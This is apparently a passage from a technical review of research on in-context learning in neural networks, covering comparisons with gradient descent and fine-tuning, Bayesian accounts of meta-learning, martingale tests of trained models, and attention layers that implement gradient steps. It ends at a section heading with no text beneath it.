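People tend to learn categories that follow a simple rule better when the examples are grouped by kind. When there is no simple rule, they tend to do better with examples in random order. Many psychologists explain this with two separate learning systems. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, reproduced both effects in a single transformer. In the human experiment they set out to match, the two advantages were 0.47 and 0.33 standard deviations.

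One of their tasks uses a grid of five colours and five animals. The colour of each coloured animal determines one coordinate of its location, and the type of animal determines the other. The learner studies nine of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, and then must locate the other 16. 47 of the 58 people who studied the row and column in separate blocks could do this, compared with 36 of the 60 who studied them shuffled together.

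Russin and colleagues first trained a transformer from random starting weights on one such grid, so that it could learn only through weight changes. It learned the nine examples better when they were shuffled than when they came in blocks, because in blocks the weight changes for the second group overwrote those for the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Even with shuffled examples, it did poorly on the 16 new combinations.

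The researchers then trained a transformer on 12,000 versions of the task, froze its weights, and put nine examples from a new version into its input. Presenting the examples in blocks now worked better than shuffling them, and with blocks the network located the new combinations almost perfectly. In-context learning failed when the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that no simple rule linked colours and animals to coordinates. When they unfroze the weights, the resulting errors caused large weight changes, and shuffled examples again worked better than blocks.

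The researchers also randomly blocked the network from attending to some examples in its context. The more examples they blocked, the worse the network generalised from the context and the more errors it made during training, but the better it retained the examples once the context was gone. Blocking attention therefore harmed in-context learning and helped learning in the weights, as the second kind of dissociation requires. It helped indirectly, because gradient descent changes the weights more when the errors are larger.

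The preference for blocks, however, came from the training data, so it is not a general property of learning in activations. All 12,000 training tasks were blocked, and Russin and colleagues confirmed that this caused the preference. Two older language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, showed the same preference without such training, so ordinary text may also encourage it.

The comparison is also uneven because the network that learned in context had already trained on thousands of grids, while the one that learned in its weights had no earlier training on them. Some of the difference between them must come from this experience rather than from where the learning took place. Russin and colleagues think one network can produce the double dissociations that led psychologists to propose two systems, so they don't treat in-context and in-weight learning as separate systems.

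### What each process learns first

*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) examines the order in which learners pick up the parts of a task. Rabinowitz trained recurrent networks on many related tasks, froze their weights, and compared their progress on a new task with that of ordinary networks learning one task by gradient descent. If inner adaptation were just faster gradient descent, both kinds of network should learn the parts in the same order.

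In the simplest case, the learner has to find a matrix $W$ from examples of $y = Wx$ plus a little noise. Any such matrix is a sum of simple pieces, called singular modes:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each piece maps one input direction, $v_k$, to one output direction, $u_k$, and scales it by a factor $s_k$. A multi-layer network trained by gradient descent learns the pieces with large $s_k$ first. The frozen recurrent network learned them at nearly the same pace. The second task was to fit a curve made of five sine waves, and the third was a bandit with five situations, each with its own best arm. The table shows how many times longer the slow part of each task took than the fast part.

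| Task | Slow part compared with fast part | Gradient descent | Frozen recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | a piece with $s_k$ 50 times smaller | 9 | 1.05 |
| Curve | highest frequency against lowest | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Bandit | last situation learned against first | about 400 | 4.3 |

When Rabinowitz trained the same kind of recurrent network by gradient descent on a single matrix, it learned the large pieces first, as the ordinary network did, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference.

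The figure of 400 in the table is due to the learner's shared parameters rather than to gradient descent as such. The ordinary bandit learner shared some parameters across situations, so learning the best arm in one situation made it try fewer arms in the others. With a separate network for each situation, the slowdown for gradient descent fell to about 2, less than the frozen network's 3.9 under the same conditions.

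Prior experience also differs. The recurrent network had trained on 80 million episodes of matrix problems before its test. Rabinowitz attributes the different learning curves to the expectations that such training builds in.

### The same examples in the prompt and in training

Comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on new examples, comes closer to a fair test. The same model can get the examples either in its prompt or as training data, so both processes start from the same general knowledge.

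In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to classify pairs of numbers between 0 and 99. Each pair belonged to one of two classes with meaningless names, depending on which side of a straight line it fell. With the same examples in the same order, the model improved at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy through in-context learning and fine-tuning.

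In-context learning and fine-tuning led to different mistakes, though. In context, the model tended to draw the line too close to the diagonal, as if the task were to pick the larger of the two numbers. Its estimate was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. This bias was weaker after fine-tuning. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had collapsed into two opposite clusters, one for each class, while in context they continued to reflect the particular numbers.

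The order of the examples could also disrupt in-context learning. When the two classes strictly alternated in the prompt, the model assigned every test pair to the class that came next in the alternation, even if the prompt had already placed that pair in the other class. But Confavreux and colleagues report this test only for in-context learning, so it doesn't show a contrast with fine-tuning. They conclude that models of this size probably learn in context by drawing on expectations from pretraining rather than by literally carrying out gradient descent.

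The gap can be much larger with facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented celebrities, such as the director of a nonexistent film. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that put each name before its description, then had it pick the right name for a given description. Its accuracy was near zero because it tended to pick names that had been answers during training. When the model was given all the sentences in its prompt instead, it was almost always right.

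One might object that answering from a text in the prompt is closer to looking something up than to learning, because the model has the facts and the question together, whereas fine-tuning has to change the weights before anyone asks. Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy that fits this explanation. They had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the training texts, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrities as the one with the prompt. The weights can evidently store a reversed fact, even though gradient descent on the original sentence alone does not teach it.

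The advantage of in-context learning also depends on the material. In an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, where many facts support one another, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. For categories with only one fact in the data, in-context learning was hardly better than fine-tuning.

### How the training data tip the balance

A network can be able to learn both in its weights and from its context, and still rely on only one. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight labelled images followed by one to classify, and every character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore store the labels in its weights or, if the same character appeared earlier in the sequence, copy the label from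 there. The researchers tested which it did by using new characters with arbitrary labels that only the context could supply, and familiar characters that were missing from the context.

The more often the training sequences repeated the character in question, the better the networks did on the first test and the worse they did on the second. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effects. Most training sets produced one ability at the expense of the other, but one set produced both. In that set, the frequency of the character with rank $x$ was proportional to $1/x$, roughly as with words in natural language. A few characters were then common enough to be worth memorising, while the many rare ones kept the context useful.

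Recurrent networks of the same size stayed at chance on the new characters. Recurrent networks can learn in context when their training tasks demand it, as the bandit experiments show, so this result presumably reflects what they learn when memorising would also work.

(*Dual Process Learning* offers a more direct check for stored knowledge. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) replaces the learned representation of a word with a random one. If the model can still do the task, it isn't relying on anything its weights store about that word.)

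Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain the trade-off with a simple model:

$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\, g(x) + \bigl(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\bigr)\, h(\tilde x)$$

Here $x$ is the item to classify and $\tilde x$ is the same item together with its context. The predictor $g$ uses only what the weights store about $x$, and $h$ uses only the labels in the context. The gate $\alpha$ favours whichever has the lower expected error. With $C$ possible labels and $N$ training examples of an item, the avoidable error of a good $g$ is at most about

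$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}$$

leaving out a smaller term. With two labels this comes to 0.115 after 10 examples, 0.023 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. The error of $h$ doesn't shrink in this way, because some of the context is usually irrelevant. If one of eight context examples has the wrong label, and attention can focus only to a fixed degree, the error stays above roughly 0.019. So for an item with a single correct label, the weights become the better source somewhat past 100 examples.

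The model predicts that in-context learning will appear for rare items and fade as training goes on. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, it faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, but did not fade when they made the inputs noisy enough that memorising worked badly. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Gemini Nano, on eight questions about where certain people live. When the prompt gave a different city for one of these people, the original model always answered with that city, while the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised one.

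### Why in-context learning can fade

In-context learning can also fade when both sources would be equally accurate in the long run, a case the gate model leaves open. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues found this across a range of model sizes and data sets, and suggested that a penalty on large weights might preserve in-context learning. By contrast, in the minimal model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), a penalty on the attention weights makes in-context learning fade if the network has memorised the data well enough. Both results can be right, because a penalty on the memorising part of a network should instead slow memorisation.

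Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what replaces in-context learning when a two-layer transformer loses it, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. The final network used its weights to pick the right label, but it did not rely on memory alone, because it still needed that label to appear somewhere in the context. It ignored which image the label was paired with. The researchers tested this by swapping the two labels in the context. Early in training the network mostly followed the swapped labels, but by the end it gave the label from training.

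The two strategies shared the network's second layer. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, the behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very beginning of training. The switch between strategies took place in the first layer. The shared layer also helped in-context learning to develop. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned slowly, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended training with the hybrid strategy. In-context learning did not fade when the image to classify was an exact copy of one in the context.

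Two strategies can differ sharply in behaviour without being separate parts of a network. Researchers also use the term "in-weight learning" both for changing the weights and for answering from what the weights store. The work on fading is about the second sense. Gradient descent built both the stored labels and the copying mechanism, so the competition between these two sources of an answer gives no direct evidence of two update rules.

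### Could a look-up table do the same?

The comparisons with gradient descent do provide such evidence, but a very simple procedure could produce similar results. For the curve-fitting task, Rabinowitz built a table of about a million curves, covering 16 possible positions for each of the five sine waves ($16^5 = 1{,}048{,}576$). After each new data point, the procedure weighted every curve by how well it fitted the points so far and predicted the weighted average. Although the curves in the table never changed, the procedure learned all five frequencies at about the same time, much like the frozen network and unlike gradient descent.

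The table for Russin and colleagues' grid would be far smaller. The five colours and the five animals can each be ordered in 120 ways, and either set can go on either axis, which makes 28,800 possible grids. Nine examples covering a full row and a full column are enough to identify the grid. A program could then locate every new combination correctly by finding the matching grid and reading off the answer, without combining any rules.

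The network probably did more than look up stored training grids, since it trained on 12,000 grids and succeeded on others that the researchers had held out. Rabinowitz's curve-fitting network looks more like a table in this respect, because after training only on curves made of the three higher frequencies, it did not fit the lower frequencies at all.

A difference from gradient descent is therefore good evidence for a separate update rule, but that criterion is easy to meet. The table of curves meets it because it uses Bayes' rule to reweight fixed possibilities by how well they fit the evidence, instead of adjusting weights to reduce a loss.

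## Adaptation as Bayesian conditioning

Rabinowitz built the table of curves by hand, but training can also produce a network that predicts as such a table would. Ortega and colleagues explain why. When a network with memory is trained on many tasks to predict what comes next, predicting by Bayes' rule gives the lowest possible average loss. The hypotheses are the training tasks, and their prior probabilities are how often each task appears in training.

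### The best predictor for a mixture of tasks

Suppose a programmer has a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. For each training sequence, the programmer draws a coin and flips it repeatedly, and the network receives the results but not the kind of coin. In general, the programmer draws a task $\theta$ with probability $p(\theta)$, the prior, and then a sequence $x$ with probability $p(x\mid\theta)$.

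Before each symbol, the network gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. Its log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came. Over a whole sequence these losses add up to $-\log q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the product of the network's probabilities. The outer learner tries to minimise the average loss

$$L(q)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)\,\bigl[-\log q(x)\bigr]$$

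The network never sees $\theta$, so $q(x)$ is the same whichever task produced $x$. We can therefore add up over the tasks first, which leaves only the overall probability of each sequence, $p(x)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)$:

$$L(q)=-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)+\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Only the last sum depends on the network. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is never negative and is zero only when $q=p$. The best predictor therefore gives every sequence its overall probability $p(x)$. To get its prediction for a single symbol, divide the probability of the sequence including that symbol by the probability of the sequence before it:

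$$q^{*}(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_{\le t})}{p(x_{<t})}=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid x_{<t})\;p(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

This is the posterior predictive, an average of the predictions for each task, weighted by the task's probability given the past. Bayes' rule comes in through the data, not through anything programmed into the network or the loss. Ortega and colleagues therefore call the data "Bayes-filtered".

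With the two coins, about 500 of 1,000 training sequences start with heads, 400 from the 80% coin and 100 from the 20% coin. About 340 of those 500 land heads again on the next flip, 320 from the first coin and 20 from the second, which is 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. A network that only matches the frequencies in its training data will therefore also predict heads with 68% probability.

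The derivation also bounds the extra loss from not knowing the task. The sum $p(x)$ includes the term for the true task $\theta^{*}$, so it is at least $p(\theta^{*})\,p(x\mid\theta^{*})$. The best predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor given the task by at most $-\log_2 p(\theta^{*})$ bits, however long the sequence. This limit is one bit for the two coins and about 20 bits for a million equally likely tasks.

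A real network reaches this ideal only if some setting of its weights can represent it and training finds that setting. Sequences that rarely occur in training contribute little to the loss, so a network can come very close to the minimum loss and still predict badly on them.

### What the memory has to hold

The derivation also shows why a network that reaches the ideal needs a sufficient statistic, like the coin predictor's two counts. Its memory must distinguish any two histories whose posterior predictives differ now or could differ later, and it can merge all others.

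With the two coins, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four and each tail divides them by four. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $4^{h-t}$, so the memory only has to store the difference $h-t$. For up to ten flips, this means 21 possible values instead of 66 pairs of counts. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the difference is 2, the odds are 16 to 1, and the predicted probability of heads is 13/17, or 0.76. The counting machine for coins of any bias gives 0.67 after the same flips.

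*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* includes a proof that a model without memory, however large, can't in general match the Bayesian predictor. This is because the model can't store the evidence.

Ortega and colleagues describe the trained network's inference as "amortized", meaning that the network learns during training how to make predictions without an explicit Bayesian calculation at test time. Such a calculation would have to sum over all the tasks, which is often infeasible. The trained network instead maps its memory and the latest symbol directly to a new memory and a prediction, without necessarily representing any task or its probability.

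Ortega and colleagues also argue that this can happen without anyone preparing a set of tasks. If an agent with finitely many memory states trains on one endless stream of data, some memory state must recur infinitely often. The stretches between its recurrences then work like separate training sequences, and the hidden task in each is the state of the data source when the stretch began. This gives some theoretical support to the view Scholl reported in 2020 that inner learners can emerge without anyone designing for them. Ortega and colleagues consider this a safety problem because developers can't easily control what such an agent learns to infer.

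### A prompt as evidence

Language models train on documents rather than labelled tasks, but Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to them in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by treating each document as the product of a hidden "concept". A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the kind of document from the earlier words.

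A prompt is then evidence about the concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers a biography and continues with "Polish". But real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so such prompts are improbable in training, and the derivation offers little assurance for improbable prompts.

Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still identify the right concept despite this mismatch. They model documents with hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random from word to word and determines which words are likely. After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is roughly $e^{nr}$. If each example provides more evidence against the wrong concept than the unnatural jumps between examples can obscure, the rate $r$ is negative and the wrong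 concept's weight shrinks towards zero. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

They tested this on an artificial language with five concepts, training small networks on 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt, but not when the training documents all came from a single concept or when the transitions between words were random. The networks also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as one would expect of a predictor that can only reweight the possibilities it trained on.

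One result fits the theory less well. In the version with a vocabulary of 50, a recurrent network and a 12-layer transformer had similar losses on held-out documents, 1.35 and 1.33. But on prompts with 64 examples, the recurrent network was right 95.8% of the time and the transformer 81.2%. Two networks can evidently be about equally close to the Bayesian ideal on ordinary documents but adapt quite differently to prompts.

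### When the agent's own actions are in the history

A predictor can treat everything it has seen as evidence. An agent can't, because some of what it has seen is its own doing.

Suppose one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another 10%. A network is trained on the records of experts who know which machine is better and always play it, so in those records a pull of machine A proves that A is better. The network then plays by sampling from its predictions of what an expert would do. It initially gives each machine a 50% chance and happens to pick A. If it conditions on that pull as it would on an expert's, it assigns probability 1 to A being better. It then keeps pulling A however often A fails to pay, because in the records a failure only meant that the expert had been unlucky. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions.

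The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, meaning choices that came from outside the process the agent is trying to understand. For an action $a$ followed by an observation $o$, the two updates are

$$\text{expert's action: } p(\theta\mid a,o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(a\mid\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$\text{own action: } p(\theta\mid a,o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The factor $p(a\mid\theta)$ is omitted because the agent chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$. After one unrewarded pull of A, the correct probability that A is better is 0.1, but the deluded agent gives 1.

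Ortega et al. build this into training by letting the network choose its own actions and using the expert's preferred action only as the prediction target. A network that minimises this loss chooses each action with the probability that an expert would choose it, which amounts to Thompson sampling. The agents in Wang et al. and Duan et al. also avoid the delusion because they trained on the results of their own actions.

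Thompson sampling is still not the best policy. An expert who already knew the good arm would never pull the informative eleventh arm in Wang and colleagues' bandit, so an agent imitating that expert wouldn't either. The best policy needs the same posterior as Thompson sampling, but uses it to maximise expected reward over the whole episode, and so takes the value of information into account.

### Is it only conditioning?

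In a very weak sense, any program that outputs a probability for each next symbol is conditioning, even one that retrains a neural network by gradient descent after every symbol. People who call inner adaptation "just conditioning" usually mean that it falls short of learning, but conditioning in this sense can't rule out learning, just as the coin predictor's fixed mapping can't.

The description is more informative if it means applying Bayes' rule to a definite set of hypotheses. But then Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a counterexample to the contrast, because it is the best-known theoretical ideal of a general learner and uses the same formula as the coin predictor. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run, and a program $\ell$ bits long has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$. The predictor discards every program whose output disagrees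 with the data so far and averages over the rest using these weights. The limit derived above also applies here, so the total extra loss is at most 1,000 bits on data generated by any 1,000-bit program.

What varies between the coin predictor and Solomonoff induction is the breadth of the prior:

| Hypotheses | What the memory must hold | A pattern it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time | heads minus tails | a fair coin |
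| Coin with any fixed bias | both counts | a bias that jumps |
| Bias that jumps at unknown moments | evidence about when it last jumped | strict alternation |
| All computable sequences | in general, the whole history | none that is computable |

A narrow prior can lead to confident errors. Suppose the two-coin predictor sees 100 flips of a fair coin, with 55 heads and 45 tails. The odds in favour of the 80% coin are then $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, although the observed frequency of heads is much closer to 50%. More flips don't help, because no hypothesis in the prior fits. A predictor with a uniform prior over biases would give the next flip a 56/102, or about 0.55, probability of heads.

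Solomonoff induction is incomputable, and its claim to universality is disputed. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that no learning method, Bayesian or otherwise, is truly universal, and that the requirements on a universal predictor conflict over what is computable. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal method for learning the prior itself, but concedes that this method is just as incomputable. It cites Tom Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. These are objections to Solomonoff induction's universality and practicality, and they give no reason to deny that a system that conditions on a very broad prior learns.

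Networks can at least train on broader data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on the outputs of programs run on universal Turing machines, which are idealised general-purpose computers. The results suggest that such data help networks learn general prediction strategies. How much an inner process could learn is therefore a more useful question than whether it performs Bayesian conditioning, and the answer depends on which hypotheses the network's predictions in effect take into account.

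### A test based on imagined data

If the Bayesian account is to explain what trained networks do, it has to be possible for a network to fail it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. It applies to data whose order is irrelevant, such as flips of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian predictor's forecast for the next item must equal its forecast for any later one:

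$$p(x_{n+1}=z\mid x_{1:n})=p(x_{n+k}=z\mid x_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k$$

This is the martingale property. It implies that a predictor can't change its average forecast by making up data for itself.

The coin counter passes. After three heads and one tail, it gives heads a probability of 4/6. Let it generate the next flip from its own forecast. With probability 4/6 the flip is heads and the forecast rises to 5/7, and with probability 2/6 it is tails and the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

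$$\tfrac46\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac26\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac{28}{42}=\tfrac46$$

which is where it started. A predictor that squares the counts before applying the same formula fails. It starts at 10/12, or 0.83, moves to 17/19 after heads or 10/15 after tails, and averages 0.86. It has become more confident in heads without any new evidence.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a company halfway through a drug trial that is deciding whether to stop early. The company uses a language model to simulate the results of the remaining 50 patients many times. If the model lacks the martingale property, the simulated results shift the estimate even though they add no new data.

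They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, up to GPT-4, on coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, and short statements about symptoms and disease. They compared each model's continuations of a data set with those of a Bayesian reference model. Given 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the expected range when the continuation was 25 flips long, but departures were more common when it was 100. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the property in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the medical statements, both departed from it there. As the prompt included more coin flips, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than a Bayesian model's would.

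Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the models don't treat such data the way a Bayesian would if they knew that the order was irrelevant. The ideal predictor for a coin whose bias jumps at random moments, for example, is Bayesian but fails the martingale test. After a long run of heads, it may give heads a probability of 0.95 on the next flip but only about 0.5 on the thousandth flip from now, because the bias will probably have changed by then. Text is full of changes of topic and of patterns in which order matters, so it may be reasonable for a language model not to treat order as irrelevant. The same could be true of the model that Confavreux and colleagues found continuing an alternation of labels.

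Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They kept most continuations short for this reason, and compared each model with the range of results that a Bayesian reference would produce. Their results are therefore hard to dismiss as noise, but they can't show whether a model is Bayesian with a different prior or has no consistent prior.

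### Networks trained on a known prior

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing the prior themselves and computing the ideal predictions. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* did so for coins whose bias jumps. In one version, a jump occurs at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2, and the same rule is then applied recursively to each half. An efficient exact Bayesian algorithm exists for this case. On 10,000 new sequences of 256 flips, an LSTM trained on such data predicted as well as that algorithm and better than a strong Bayesian algorithm that made different assumptions about the jumps. The LSTM had therefore apparently learned the pattern of jumps specific to its training data.

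Matching the ideal predictor's average loss is a fairly lenient test, since different procedures can have similar losses. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, also worked out how the ideal predictor would behave under conditions absent from the network's training, including some in which that predictor would go wrong.

Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences in which each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. They then shuffled which symbol stood for which pair, without any signal to the network. A Bayesian predictor that uses the old meanings still assumes two independent processes, which no longer fit the data, so it keeps incurring extra loss however long the sequence is. Feder and Urbanke calculated in advance that this extra loss would settle at 2.237 bits per symbol in one setting. After 1,024 symbols, it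 was 2.299 bits per symbol for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer.

Another test examined predictions made right after a symbol's first appearance, when the sequence contains no evidence about what follows it. In some sources, certain symbols were more common everywhere, so a Bayesian predictor could still make an informed guess. Transformers trained on those sources came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Those trained on sources without such symbols guessed almost uniformly, and a uniform guess is correct for those sources.

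These networks are small, with at most 26 million weights, and some needed more capacity to find hidden structure. When the pairing of symbols changed from sequence to sequence, two-layer transformers did no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing. Eight-layer transformers with more training came close to the ideal predictor. Their loss was 0.040 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the source, compared with 0.038 for the ideal predictor. A network can therefore be nearly Bayesian over a simpler set of hypotheses than the one used to generate its data.

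Feder and Urbanke note that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a transformer computes a posterior. One reason is that predictors with different priors can make the same forecast. Suppose one predictor puts all its prior probability on a fair coin, and another splits its prior equally between a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Both initially give heads a probability of 0.5, but after a single head the first still gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.68.

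Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this kind of difference to recover a network's implicit prior. They have the network generate many long sequences from an empty prompt and record the share of ones in each. If the network is close to Bayesian, the shares are approximately draws from its prior over coins. Starting from a non-empty prompt gives draws from its posterior. For a transformer trained on coins of every bias, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact posterior.

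The method can also show when a network's prior differs from the one in its training data. Transformers trained on eight regression tasks had a prior concentrated on those tasks. Transformers trained on more tasks had posteriors closer to those of a predictor whose prior covers all tasks of the same general kind. Raventós and colleagues found a similar shift in 2023 by studying predictions. A network with this broader prior is no longer the best predictor for its training tasks, but it can adapt to tasks outside them.

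On regression prompts unlike those in training, the posterior recovered from the eight-task network matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the network differs from both references or the method fails, because the method assumes that the network's continuations are nearly those of a Bayesian.

### Good decisions without a consistent posterior

Agents do worse on such tests. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best arm of a bandit from a record of earlier pulls. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it performs Thompson sampling.

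For ordinary bandits, a Thompson sampler needs only the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm. Chen and colleagues therefore altered the records of past pulls in ways that kept these figures the same. They sorted the pulls by reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with others that had the same average. The transformer's choices changed systematically in every test, across three kinds of bandit and all record lengths. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the network so that order couldn't affect its choices, replacing the rewards still changed them.

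They also gave two variants of the network the ability to generate rewards, so that the martingale test could apply. One variant failed the test every time and the other nearly every time. In one kind of bandit, the second variant's total reward still stayed close to that of Thompson sampling.

The failures are clear, but each test used 5,000 samples, enough for even a small systematic shift to give a tiny p-value. Records sorted by reward would also almost never appear in training, so the loss did little to train the network to handle them correctly. The variant that always failed the martingale test was trained to predict the best arm together with that arm's reward, so the histories it generates contain rewards typical of best arms. Even an exact Bayesian would probably become too optimistic if it treated them as ordinary pulls. The other variant, which predicts the next pull and its reward,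 gives a cleaner result, and it also mostly failed.

A network that lacks the martingale property can still be useful as a statistical tool. TabPFN is a transformer trained on synthetic tables that fills in missing values in new tables without changing its weights. Earlier studies found that it lacks the martingale property, and *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) found that it also departs from a looser condition. *TabMGP* still used TabPFN's continuations to put ranges around unknown quantities, and the ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) proves that even weaker conditions are enough to recover an approximate posterior. In the paper's checks, a small transformer trained on coin flips was consistent with those conditions.

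So a violation refutes the claim that a network exactly follows Bayes' rule for the hypotheses the test assumes. It doesn't refute the derivation, which concerns the lowest possible loss rather than the loss training reaches. The network may also still be learning from its context, since even a crude estimator, such as the one with squared counts, improves with evidence.

Passing the test does not show how a network arrives at its predictions. To find out, researchers have to look at its internal states, as Mikulik and colleagues did. For example, if the task is to fit a straight line and the prior over slopes is Gaussian, the posterior predictive mean comes from solving a penalised least-squares problem. A network could reach that solution with a stored formula or by taking repeated steps of gradient descent in its activations.

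## Adaptation as gradient descent inside the network

Gradient descent needs a quantity to adjust, a loss to reduce and a step size. Finding all three in the activations of a frozen network would be strong evidence that training had produced a learning algorithm there.

A network that adapts by running gradient descent internally would come close enough to what people mean by a second learning algorithm. The inner process would adjust different numbers from the outer learner, with its own step size, and would reduce errors on different data, namely the examples in the context. On a strict reading, the network would still fail the test of a separate update rule, because the outer learner uses gradient descent too.

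### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the input to a network contains two examples, $x=1$ with $y=2$ and $x=2$ with $y=4$, and the network has to predict $y$ for $x=3$. A simple learner could predict $wx$, start with $w=0$, and improve $w$ by gradient descent on the squared error:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w=0$ the sum on the right is $(0-2)\cdot1+(0-4)\cdot2=-10$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, $w$ becomes 1, and the prediction for $x=3$ is 3. At $w=1$ the sum is $-5$, so the second step gives $w=1.5$ and a prediction of 4.5. Each step halves the remaining error, so the predictions approach 6, the least-squares answer.

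von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give weights with which one attention layer makes the same prediction as one gradient step. An attention layer compares the item it is working on, the query, with the other items and gives each a score. It then adds up contributions from those items, weighted by their scores. In the construction, each item holds an $x$ and a $y$, the score is the product of the two $x$ values, and the contribution is the stored $y$. For the query $x=3$ the layer computes

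$$0.1\,(1\cdot3)\cdot2+0.1\,(2\cdot3)\cdot4=0.6+2.4=3$$

Standard transformers first apply softmax, which converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The construction omits this step, so its attention layer is "linear".

A second gradient step depends on the errors left by the first. The first layer also computes these errors, by subtracting from each stored $y$ what the new $w$ would predict for it. This changes the stored values from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights then fits these errors and adds $0.1\,(1\cdot3)\cdot1+0.1\,(2\cdot3)\cdot2=1.5$ to the prediction.

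| Layers completed | Implied $w$ | Stored $y$ values | Prediction for $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25, 0.5 | 5.25 |

The learning shows up only as changes to the data, and the network doesn't store $w$ anywhere. Each layer performs one step of gradient descent, so the network's depth limits the number of steps.

### Other descriptions of the same step

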